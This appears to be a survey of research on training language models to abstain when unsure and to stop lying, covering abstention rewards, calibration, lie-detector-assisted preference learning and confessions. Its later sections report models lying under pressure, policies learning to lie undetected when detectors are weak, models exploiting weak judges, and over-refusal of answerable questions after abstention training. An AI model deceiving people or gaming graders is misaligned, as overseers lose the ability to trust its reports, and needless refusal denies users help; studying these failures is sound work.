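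Tests published in 2026 do not show a general increase either. *HalluWorld* (2026) measured models' errors about a simulated grid world with different reasoning budgets. GPT-5.5's error rate was 4.8 percent both without reasoning and with a high budget, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 7.2 percent without reasoning to 8.1 percent with the maximum budget. Reasoning can also help models retrieve facts. *GPT-5, Gemini-3 recall lost facts via reasoning* (Dickson, 2026) reports a study by Google Research and the Technion in which GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the tested facts but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. With longer reasoning, they recalled up to 65 percent of the facts they couldn't recall directly.

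The older pattern persists in some cases. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about more than 60,000 plausible terms and names that don't exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry". Reasoning models were often more likely than smaller general-purpose models to describe these as if they were real. But the reasoning models tested were open models from 2025.

Recent models also differ widely. The AA-Omniscience benchmark measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) reports June 2026 rates of 28 percent for GLM-5.2 and 94 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, both of which reason before answering. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a rate of 4.2 percent for that Google model on a version of the benchmark updated in November.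 Whether a model reasons is therefore a poor guide to how often it will make something up.

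## Can training teach a model to admit what it does not know?

Training can teach a model to say "I don't know" when it would probably be wrong, as long as the reward or the labels make an error worse than an abstention. Most ordinary training and testing does not do this. In some experiments, methods that do this have cut false answers by half or more, but the models often stop giving some right answers as well. Caution learned on one kind of question carries over only partly to others.

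### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model that has a 40 percent chance of correctly naming the designer of Canberra scores 0.4 points on average if it guesses and 0 if it abstains. Guessing still has the higher average score if the chance is only 1 percent. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of scoring is a main reason false statements survive post-training. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave for a fair answer that contained a false statement.

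Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually has the same scoring rule, so it also teaches models to guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

A model cannot avoid being ignorant of some facts, such as a person's birthday, which nothing else about the person predicts. Kalai and colleagues proved that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a calibrated base model can be expected to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. But a model can always avoid a false statement by abstaining. To encourage this, they propose changing how the main benchmarks are scored instead of adding more specialised tests for hallucination, because developers can ignore those tests.

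### The answer threshold

Suppose that a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. If the model's chance of being right is q, answering earns on average

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

This is positive, and so better than abstaining, when

q > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the model should answer if it is more likely to be right than wrong. More generally, the threshold is λ/(1 + λ), so a threshold of t requires a penalty of λ = t/(1 − t).

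| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | Average score for answering at q = 0.4 | At q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

(Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

The right threshold depends on the purpose. A wrong guess in a pub quiz does little harm, while a wrong drug dose can kill someone. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold and the penalty in each question's instructions, so that the same model can answer more or less readily as the situation requires.

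The penalty only determines how cautious a model should be. To act on it, the model also needs an internal estimate of q, and much of the research below is about whether training can improve that estimate or connect it to what the model writes.

### Turning "I don't know" into preference pairs

When a model is asked who designed Canberra, "I don't know" is a better answer if the model would otherwise have invented a name, but a worse one if it would have said "Walter Burley Griffin". A labeller cannot tell which is the case from the text alone, so the labels have to be made separately for each model, starting with an estimate of what that model knows.

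Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, trained Llama 2 Chat to admit when it does not know an answer. They sampled ten of its answers to each of 8,000 trivia questions, counted how many were right, and used the results for supervised fine-tuning rather than to build preference pairs. In the simplest version, a question counts as known if at least one of the ten answers is right, and the model learns to repeat a right answer. For all other questions, it learns to apologise and say that it can't answer. Another version turns each of the ten samples into a training example, keeping the right answers and replacing the wrong ones with "I don't know". A question with three right samples produces three examples of answering and seven of abstaining.

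With the simple version, the 13-billion-parameter model abstained on 48 percent of the test questions that neither it nor the original model answered correctly. It also refused to answer 10 percent of the questions that the original had got right. The ten-example version raised these figures to 68 and 16 percent. For comparison, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the correct answers to all 8,000 questions, including those it didn't know. On 1,000 easy questions that the original model had answered perfectly, the fine-tuned model's accuracy dropped to 88 percent. This fits the finding from FLAME that training on unfamiliar facts encourages a model to invent things.

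Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, added the step to DPO. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on half of their questions, then sampled answers from it to the other half and formed two kinds of pair:

- for a known question, a right answer is preferred to "I don't know"
- for an unknown question, "I don't know" is preferred to a wrong answer.

They also added the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer, because a model trained with DPO alone sometimes couldn't reproduce the refusal sentence properly. The table gives percentages of all test questions. An abstention counts as correct only if the original model didn't know the answer.

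| Training | Right answers (TriviaQA) | Correct abstentions (TriviaQA) | Total (TriviaQA) | Total (Natural Questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, but a prompt permits "I don't know" | 37.4 | 29.6 | 66.9 | 61.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.6 | 46.2 | 74.8 | 69.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 39.3 | 38.6 | 77.9 | 66.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO | 35.9 | 40.6 | 76.5 | 65.2 |

DPO recovered the right answers that fine-tuning had lost on TriviaQA, the source of the training questions. On Natural Questions, a harder set that the model had not trained on, DPO did worse than fine-tuning alone. Cheng and colleagues explain that preference training made the model more willing to answer, which hurts its results when it knows fewer of the answers.

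These totals depend heavily on what counts as known. Cheng and colleagues required all ten sampled answers to be right, so a model that answered "Canberra" nine times out of ten would learn to say, misleadingly, that it didn't know the capital of Australia. As an answer threshold, their rule corresponds to an unlimited penalty for errors, while the one-in-ten rule in *Alignment for Honesty* corresponds to a penalty of 1/9.

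The training data also have to match the model. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on labels made for Baichuan2, which knew fewer of the answers, Llama's share of right answers fell from 28.6 to 8.9 percent.

A model that can consult documents can answer a question if either the documents or its own memory contains the answer. *Divide-Then-Align* (2025) therefore sorts questions into four groups before forming DPO pairs, and also trains the model to predict each question's group.

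### TruthRL

Online reinforcement learning rewards the model's current answers, so it doesn't need a fixed list of questions the model can and can't answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

Since an abstention earns 0, its advantage in GRPO is minus the group's average reward, which equals the share of wrong answers in the group minus the share of right ones. Abstaining is therefore encouraged exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones, which is the threshold of one half again. The table shows this for groups of four, alongside a two-valued reward that gives −1 to everything except a right answer. (GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which does not change the signs.)

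| Answers in the group | Advantage of "I don't know", three-valued reward | Two-valued reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 right, 1 wrong, 1 "I don't know" | −0.25 | −1.00 |
| 1 right, 2 wrong, 1 "I don't know" | +0.25 | −0.50 |
| 3 wrong, 1 "I don't know" | +0.75 | 0 |

With the two-valued reward, an abstention never has a positive advantage, and models trained this way soon stopped abstaining almost entirely.

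Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with web pages, and tested on CRAG and three other benchmarks (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue). The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's results on CRAG when it had the web pages. The last column shows the average share of wrong answers across all four benchmarks.

| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Wrong, four benchmarks |
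|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 54.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 58.9% |
| R-Tuning (fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels) | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 48.8% |
| DPO | 50.5% | 43.7% | 5.8% | 51.1% |
| DPO repeated on new samples, best of four rounds | 57.5% | 29.5% | 13.0% | 31.7% |
| GRPO, two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 47.7% |
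| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 18.8% |

The main result is that the model's wrong answers on CRAG fell from 43.5 to 19.4 percent. It also gave more right answers than before, so it did not simply refuse more often. Without the web pages, the average share of wrong answers over the four benchmarks fell from 53.1 to 20.5 percent, while right answers fell slightly, from 32.1 to 31.0 percent. Right answers fell more for Qwen2.5 7B, from 22.7 to 18.6 percent.

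The comparison is somewhat unfair to DPO. Wei and colleagues put "I don't know" into a DPO pair only if all 256 sampled answers to the question were wrong. For every other question, they paired a right answer with a wrong one. DPO therefore trained the model to answer even questions it got right only once in 256 attempts, whereas TruthRL's reward favours abstaining whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. This difference in thresholds, about 0.4 percent accuracy for DPO and 50 percent for TruthRL, may explain much of the gap in abstention. DPO pairs built with a higher threshold, like those of Cheng and colleagues, would have been a better test. Repeating DPO on new samples improved performance for three rounds before it fell in the fourth, so fresh samples probably account for part of TruthRL's advantage too.

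Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining. If an abstention earns a, the model should answer when q exceeds (1 + a)/2, so a reward of −0.5 puts the threshold at 0.25 and a reward of 0.5 puts it at 0.75. The model changed in the expected direction:

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 19.4% | 24.0% |
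| 0.5 | 0.75 | 15.8% | 33.7% |

TruthRL recommends a reward of 0 because it gave the highest "truthfulness score", defined as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. But that score is the average of TruthRL's own training reward, so we would expect this setting to score highest. A hospital might well prefer the setting in the last row.

### Letting the user set the threshold

A model trained with TruthRL has one fixed level of caution. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a single model to follow a confidence target stated in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues had suggested. An earlier attempt drew a random target p for each training question and set the penalty to p/(1 − p), but the resulting model behaved the same whatever the target.

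He and colleagues traced the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In a group with one abstention, which scores 0, and three wrong answers, a penalty of 1 gives an average reward of −0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the abstention's advantage is 1.73. A penalty of 9 gives an average of −6.75 and a standard deviation of 3.90, and the advantage is again 1.73. The size of the penalty cancels in any group with only two different rewards. Groups that included a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention were rare, so training gave the model almost no information about what the target meant.

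Leaving out the division restores that information, but the penalty then grows without limit as p approaches 1, so a few questions with high targets dominate training. Multiplying all the rewards for a question by (1 − p)^b counters this. It doesn't move the threshold, because it scales the value of answering and the value of abstaining (which is 0) by the same positive factor. He and colleagues raised b gradually from 0 to 1, so that the penalties were large early in training, when the model was learning to tell the targets apart, and smaller later.

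As the user's target accuracy rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model went from abstaining on about 19 percent of questions to about 49 percent, averaged over eight benchmarks. The accuracy of the answers it did give rose from about 68 to 81 percent, still about nine points below the highest target. Changing the target had little effect on TruthRL or the earlier method.

### Rewarding an accurate statement of confidence

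A model can also give an answer together with a figure for its confidence, and leave the user to decide whether that is good enough. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The reward is

R = c − (s − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have used to grade forecasts since 1950.

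If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − s)² − (1 − p)s² = 2ps − s² = p² − (s − p)²

In the last form, the squared term is zero when s = p, so p is the best confidence to state for any given answer. The average reward is then p², which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right, so the reward still favours the best answer the model can find. A model with a 40 percent chance of being right about Canberra's designer earns 0.16 on average if it states 40 percent, and −0.09 if it states 90 percent.

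The reward needs its first term, c, because with −(s − c)² alone the model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. The choice of scoring rule also matters. The logarithmic score rewards accurate confidence too, but it penalises uncertainty more heavily. If it replaced the Brier score here, an honest answer with a 40 percent chance of being right would score −0.27 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0. Deliberate errors would score better whenever the chance of being right was below about 65 percent. Damani and colleagues proved that this problem doesn't arise with the Brier score, or with other bounded scores if correctness has enough weight.

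The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with several accompanying paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting the answers into ten bands of confidence. The "other" columns average the results on six datasets covering different subjects, including trivia, science and mathematics.

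| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other | Calibration error, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on the kind of question used in training, with almost no loss of accuracy. It also did better than the alternatives on other subjects, but its calibration error there still averaged 21 points, which is large. Damani and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

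A model that is right 62 percent of the time could achieve a low calibration error by stating 62 percent confidence for every answer, which wouldn't help the user decide which answers to trust. Damani and colleagues therefore also measured how often a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. RLCR scored 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 elsewhere, while the correctness-only model scored 0.50 in both cases. RLCR's confidence figures are informative, but they are far from a reliable guide to single answers.

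Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the model trained only for correctness to reason about its uncertainty before giving a confidence figure reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without this reasoning. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

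### Hedges that match the model's own confidence

People usually express uncertainty with phrases like "probably" or "I think" rather than percentages. Chat models use these phrases too, but they often bear little relation to how consistent the models' answers are. A model asked for the capital of Australia might say "It's definitely Sydney" even though it names Canberra in four out of ten attempts.

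*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of calibration. Factual calibration compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right, as RLCR does. Faithful calibration compares stated confidence with the model's internal confidence, meaning how consistently it gives the same answer. If a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" 95 percent of the time and states 95 percent confidence, it is faithfully calibrated even though it is wrong. Faithful calibration is therefore a matter of honesty, while factual calibration also depends on whether the model's answers are true.

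Their method, reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF), trains a model to attach a confidence figure to every sentence. Training works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to a question, with a figure for each sentence.
2. The agreement among samples gives an estimate of the model's internal confidence in each sentence. F is the share of sentences whose stated figure is close to this estimate.
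3. The model predicts its own F. If the prediction is G, its self-assessment score is Z = 1 − (G − F)².
4. GRPO computes the advantages from a reward for faithfulness, with smaller terms for accuracy, factual calibration and format. If an answer's faithfulness is above the group's average, that part of its advantage is multiplied by 1 + Z.

Suppose two answers each have a faithfulness advantage of 0.2, and F is 0.8 for both. If the model predicted 0.9 for the first, Z is 0.99 and the advantage becomes 0.40. If it predicted 0.1 for the second, Z is 0.51 and the advantage becomes 0.30. Training therefore favours faithful answers that the model recognised as faithful.

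After training, a separate language model replaces the figures with suitable phrases. Developers can adapt this stage to different readers without repeating the reinforcement learning.

Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA and tested on ten datasets. The scores below measure faithful calibration from 0 to 1.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RLMF | RLMF, figures turned into words |
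|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with a prompt designed to improve their hedging, so more capable models don't necessarily hedge faithfully. For Qwen, ordinary reinforcement learning with the same rewards worked on PopQA (0.75) but failed on most other datasets, scoring as low as 0.20 on one, while RLMF scored at least 0.82 on all ten datasets. The gain for Llama was much smaller. It is not obvious why predicting its own score should help a model so much on new subjects.

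The faithfulness and accuracy of a model's confidence can also diverge. Llama's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.20 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.26 after RLMF.

### Over-refusal

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no false claims, but it is useless. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) and *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) both report that, after abstention training, models often refuse questions they could answer. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning led the model to refuse 43 percent of the questions it had previously answered correctly in all ten attempts.

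Supervised fine-tuning is probably prone to excess refusals because the refusal is the same sentence every time, while each right answer is different. Raising the probability of that one sentence for all questions is an easy way to lower the loss. Preference pairs counteract this because "I don't know" is the rejected answer whenever the model can answer correctly. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses preference training to reduce the excess refusals that fine-tuning leaves in models that answer questions about images.

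In reinforcement learning, a bad grader can cause the same problem. TruthRL normally uses a language model to decide whether an answer is right. When Wei and colleagues replaced it with a simple rule-based check, the trained model abstained on about 96 percent of CRAG questions and got essentially none right, probably because the rule rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. If a grader accepts only half of the right answers, a model that is right 80 percent of the time is marked right only 40 percent of the time. With a 50 percent threshold for answering, the model would then abstain.

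To check for over-refusal, Wei and colleagues looked at CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly. TruthRL abstained on 84.5 percent of these, compared with 24 percent of all CRAG questions, which is good evidence that it had learned to abstain selectively.

### Does abstention carry over to new subjects?

The contrast between R-Tuning and TruthRL is clearest in mathematics. Wei and colleagues tested their CRAG-trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 8B solved 83 percent of them before this training. After R-Tuning, it abstained on 91 percent and solved only 2 percent. After TruthRL, it abstained on 3 percent and solved 85 percent. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) also found that supervised training for honesty often generalises poorly.

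Supervised training can sometimes teach a model to admit what it does not know. Yang and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which Llama 2 could not have seen. The original model never declined to answer. After the simple version of their training on trivia, it declined 34 percent of these questions. After a version that also taught it to state its confidence, it declined 87 percent, while refusing only 5 percent of a set of easy questions. Stating its confidence may have made the model rely more on its own uncertainty and less on what the training questions looked like.

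Questions about invented entities are a weaker test of this training than they seem. Cheng and colleagues' DPO model declined 98 percent of such questions, but the untrained model already declined 92 percent when the prompt allowed it to.

It is harder for a model to recognise that a question has no determinate answer. In a logic problem, an honest model should give a conclusion only if the premises entail it. Researchers can test this by representing a chain of deductions as a graph and altering one link in half of the problems so that the conclusion no longer follows. GRPO performs poorly on such problems because nearly all of the model's early attempts fail, and the negative rewards can cause training to collapse. Adding a correct worked solution to each group of sampled answers stabilises training and improves the results.

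*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar weakness when a question about people's preferences didn't give enough information to settle the answer. The models made unstated assumptions instead of abstaining, for example by completing a partial ranking in alphabetical order. Offering "uncertain" as an explicit option solved the problem in some settings but not in others. Where it didn't, rewarding abstention can't help much unless training also teaches the model to recognise that information is missing.

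## Can training stop a model from saying what it knows to be false?

Training can make a model lie much less often, but none of the methods tested so far stops it completely. The main difficulty is knowing when a statement is a lie, because that depends on what the model represents as true as well as on the facts. Developers have looked for evidence of lying in the model's internal activity, its reports on its own conduct, and the judgements of graders who apply written criteria.

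### Lies and errors

A model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia is lying if it internally represents Canberra as the capital, or has just read in a document that Canberra is the capital. Otherwise it has made an error. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model lied or made an error.

One solution is to put the truth in the prompt. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, count an answer as deceptive if it directly contradicts earlier text in the conversation. In one of their examples, the model runs an app, and its instructions include a log entry showing that the app recommended unsuitable content to underage users on 1 September. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. If the model replies that there were no incidents, it can't be because it lacked the information.

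Lies about general knowledge are harder to establish. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, first ask a model a question in neutral terms. They then ask it again in a situation that gives the model a reason to answer differently, such as acting as a family's publicity agent. If the second answer contradicts the first, it is a candidate lie, and GPT-5 reviews it with full information about the case. This review changed about 25 percent of the labels. Some answers had probably changed at random rather than because of the pressure, and a model playing a role may not be making a sincere assertion.

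### Why rewarding accuracy is not enough

Most leading models of early 2025 scored well on truthfulness tests but often lied when a prompt pressured them, according to *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests honesty separately from accuracy. The newsletter *AISN 49 Superintelligence Strategy* adds that the larger models in that study were more accurate but no more honest.

One would expect this if accuracy training mostly uses plain factual questions. Suppose a model always answers "Canberra" when a user asks for the capital of Australia. With GRPO, the model learns nothing from the question, because all its sampled answers get the same reward. Now suppose a tour operator instructs the model to persuade customers that Sydney is the capital. If training never included a situation like this, the reward for accuracy has not directly discouraged the lie.

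An accuracy reward also requires a grader that can check the answer. A grader can use Wikipedia to check who designed Canberra, but not what an app recommended on 1 September or whether an AI agent removed a safety monitor. When a grader can't check a claim, training may reward the most convincing answer, as in the experiments of Wen and colleagues.

### Adding a lie detector to preference labelling

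Cundy and Gleave studied a case in which ordinary labellers prefer a lie to the truth unless someone points out the lie. Trusted labellers do recognise lies, but they are too expensive to label everything. The proposed method, scalable oversight via lie detectors (SOLiD), works as follows:

1. Trusted labellers mark a small set of answers as truthful or deceptive. In most of the experiments, this set was 5 percent of the data.
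2. A simple classifier learns to predict these labels from the model's internal activity at the end of each answer.
3. The classifier checks the rest of the data. Trusted labellers review the answers it flags, and ordinary labellers handle the others.
4. The resulting preference pairs go into DPO, or into a reward model for GRPO.

To test the method, Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 prompts, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. They simulated the labellers by giving an undetected lie a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers then choose an undetected lie over the truth σ(1) = 73 percent of the time and a detected lie σ(−2) = 12 percent of the time. (The paper gives the second figure as 5 percent, but its formula gives 12.)

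If the detector catches a share t of the lies, the share of pairs in which the lie wins is

0.12t + 0.73(1 − t)

A detector that catches 82 percent of lies therefore produces a dataset in which the preferred answer is a lie about 23 percent of the time.

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-4o judged whether the trained model's answers were deceptive. DPO gave deception rates below 25 percent with detectors of realistic quality. In one run with a detector that caught 82 percent of lies, the rate was 15 percent.

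GRPO produced honest policies when the lie detector was accurate enough. With a detector that caught 95 percent of lies, 8 percent of answers were deceptive. A strong KL penalty also helped by keeping the policy close to a mostly honest reference model. *Avoiding AI Deception*, the team's summary, reports that with a detector that caught about 68 percent of lies, strengthening the penalty cut GRPO's deception rate from a peak of 95 percent to about 25 percent. With weaker detectors and weaker penalties, GRPO produced policies that usually lied without being detected.

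### Why DPO lied less often

DPO and GRPO learned from the same labels, and in theory they have the same optimum. An undetected lie has a reward 1 higher than the truth, so with β = 1 the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of telling it by exp(1), or 2.7. A detected lie has a reward 2 lower than the truth, so its odds fall by a factor of 7.4. If the DPO model had reached this optimum, it would have been no more honest than the GRPO model.

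To lie successfully, a policy must learn which lies earn the higher reward. GRPO scores each of the policy's own attempts, whereas DPO uses only one truthful and one deceptive answer per prompt, neither written by the policy. Cundy and Gleave think this makes it hard for DPO to learn what distinguishes successful lies from unsuccessful ones, though it can still learn how often labellers prefer lies overall.

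The results fit this explanation. As the detector got worse, DPO's deception rate rose gradually and stayed fairly close to the share of pairs in which the lie was the preferred answer, while GRPO's rate jumped. Part of the reason may be the fine-tuning stage before DPO, in which the model imitates the preferred answers. If 23 percent of those answers are lies, the reference model will tend to lie about 23 percent of the time before DPO begins.

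DPO did better here because it optimised the labels less thoroughly, though this was a disadvantage in the experiments on factual accuracy. The protection could easily disappear, because running DPO repeatedly on fresh samples would bring back some exploration, and a more capable model might learn the same pattern from fewer examples. Improving the detector, rather than the optimiser, changes what the labels reward.

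The experiment is also simpler than real preference training. It used one dataset, simulated labellers and models that their developer had already trained to be honest. Every pair contrasted a truthful answer with a deceptive one, whereas many real pairs contain two honest answers of different quality. Those are the pairs for which ordinary labellers are useful, so the experiment can't show how much of their contribution is preserved.

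### Larger models and unfamiliar data

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested the method on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They used a variant of GRPO, not DPO, and adjusted the penalty so that every policy ended at about the same KL divergence from its reference model.

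With a detector that caught 99 percent of lies during labelling, the share of answers that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34 percent for the smallest Llama model to 14 percent for the largest. (These figures leave out the lies that the detector caught, so they aren't directly comparable with the deception rates above.)

Larger policies lied less, apparently because their reference models were more honest to begin with. This wasn't obvious in advance. Detectors tend to work better on larger models, but larger reward models may also learn more precisely which lies the labellers prefer. Larger policies lied less even though larger reward models favoured undetected lies more strongly when the detector caught 80 percent of lies or fewer. The decrease in lying with model size is robust only for detectors that catch at least 80 percent of lies, and the researchers ran few experiments on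 the largest model.

The method was much more sensitive to differences between the detector's training data and the answers it had to check. A detector that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on other models' answers flagged more than half of Llama 8B's truthful answers at the settings that caught the most lies. When set to catch 90 percent of lies, detectors trained on the MASK data flagged more than 30 percent of truthful answers from Qwen models.

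False alarms matter because most answers are normally truthful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are lies, and a detector flags 90 of them but also 30 percent of the 900 truthful answers. Trusted labellers must then review 360 answers, of which 270 are truthful, so the detector saves much less work than intended.

A cheaper version rejects flagged answers automatically, with no trusted labeller after the detector's training. It worked about as well as the standard version, even in one test where the detector flagged roughly half of the truthful answers. Such a detector can still favour truthful answers overall. If it flags nearly all lies and half of the truthful answers, labellers choose at random when it flags both answers and choose the truthful one 88 percent of the time when it flags only the lie. They therefore still choose the truthful answer in about 69 percent of comparisons. But such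 a dataset would also teach a model to avoid any kind of truthful answer that the detector tends to flag, and DolusChat has no quality measure that would show whether the model's answers got worse as a result.

Hopkins and colleagues found a similar problem with another kind of detector. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a conversation and answer the question "Did you lie?". Each detector's score was how often it ranked a lie above a truthful answer, so guessing would give 0.5. On the types of lie used in training, the score rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training. Detectors trained on one kind of feigned inability could recognise another, but those trained on factual lies did not carry over to role-play. The detectors seem to have learned the surface features of each situation instead of anything common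 to lies.

### Confessions

A different approach is to ask the model what it did. In one of Hopkins and colleagues' tests, the large model Qwen3 235B identified lies almost perfectly with simple prompts and no extra training. The smaller models did much worse. Models were better at judging a conversation that the prompt attributed to another AI than at reporting on themselves.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training meant to make such reports more reliable. Joglekar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to add a confession, a separate report, after its main answer when prompted by a system message. In the confession, the model lists the instructions and objectives that its answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

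The reward for the main answer depends on the usual mixture of correctness, helpfulness, style and safety. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. If a model cheats on a test, admitting it therefore doesn't reduce the reward for its answer, and the confession earns a higher reward than a denial would.

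In one published example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes the letter and labels each sentence "(12)" or "(18)", but the counts are wrong. In its confession, it reports that it did not meet the word-count requirement.

OpenAI reports that the model misbehaved without confessing an average of 4.4 percent of the time on tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. This is a share of all answers, so a model that misbehaved in 4 percent of its answers and never confessed would score slightly better. The DeepLearning.AI article *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour in 11 of the 12 evaluations, so it hid or missed more than half in the other.

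The same article gives a breakdown for five tests of hallucination:

| What the model did | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The four figures add up to 95.3 percent. The model confessed to about 93 percent of its hallucinations, but it also falsely confessed after about 21 percent of the answers that had none. About 78 percent of its confessions were correct.

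In confession training, the reward model assesses whether the report is accurate and supported by evidence, so it doesn't need labels that record whether the model actually broke a rule. OpenAI argues that an honest account is usually easier to write than a false one that would convince this judge. To test this, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge for both the main answer and the confession. The model learned to exploit the judge in its main answer, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all of its failures. This is encouraging, although the argument probably applies best to conduct that leaves evidence in the conversation. For example, a judge can check the "(12)" after a sentence by counting the words, but a model's account of why it chose an answer is much harder to check.

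Nearly all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model hadn't noticed. This suggests that the model wasn't concealing its conduct, but it also makes the effect of the training hard to judge. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without the training, which may have made its reports more thorough rather than more honest. A more demanding test would start from a model that lies in its confessions.

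Confessions also don't stop a model from lying in its main answer, but they make the lie easier to find. A developer can then withhold the answer or use the confession to improve training. *Split Personality Training* (2026) suggests a stricter separation, in which the honest reporter is a small set of added weights that is switched off while the model writes its main answer, so training the reporter can't change that answer.

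### Does honesty training carry over to other lies?

A developer can't anticipate every situation in which a model might lie, so any training method has to generalise. Anthropic's *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* (November 2025) compared several techniques in five settings where models make statements they apparently represent as false. In three of the settings, earlier training had taught the models to lie. Simple methods worked best. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the rate of honest answers from 27 to 65 percent, although the examples were unrelated to the subjects of the lies. When researchers separately asked the models whether their statements were true, the models' answers ranked lies as more likely to be false than truthful statements 82 to 88 percent of the time.

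The comparison also included a section of the output reserved for honest answers, similar to a confession. Training that section specifically did no better than making the model's ordinary answers more honest and then asking it for an honest response.

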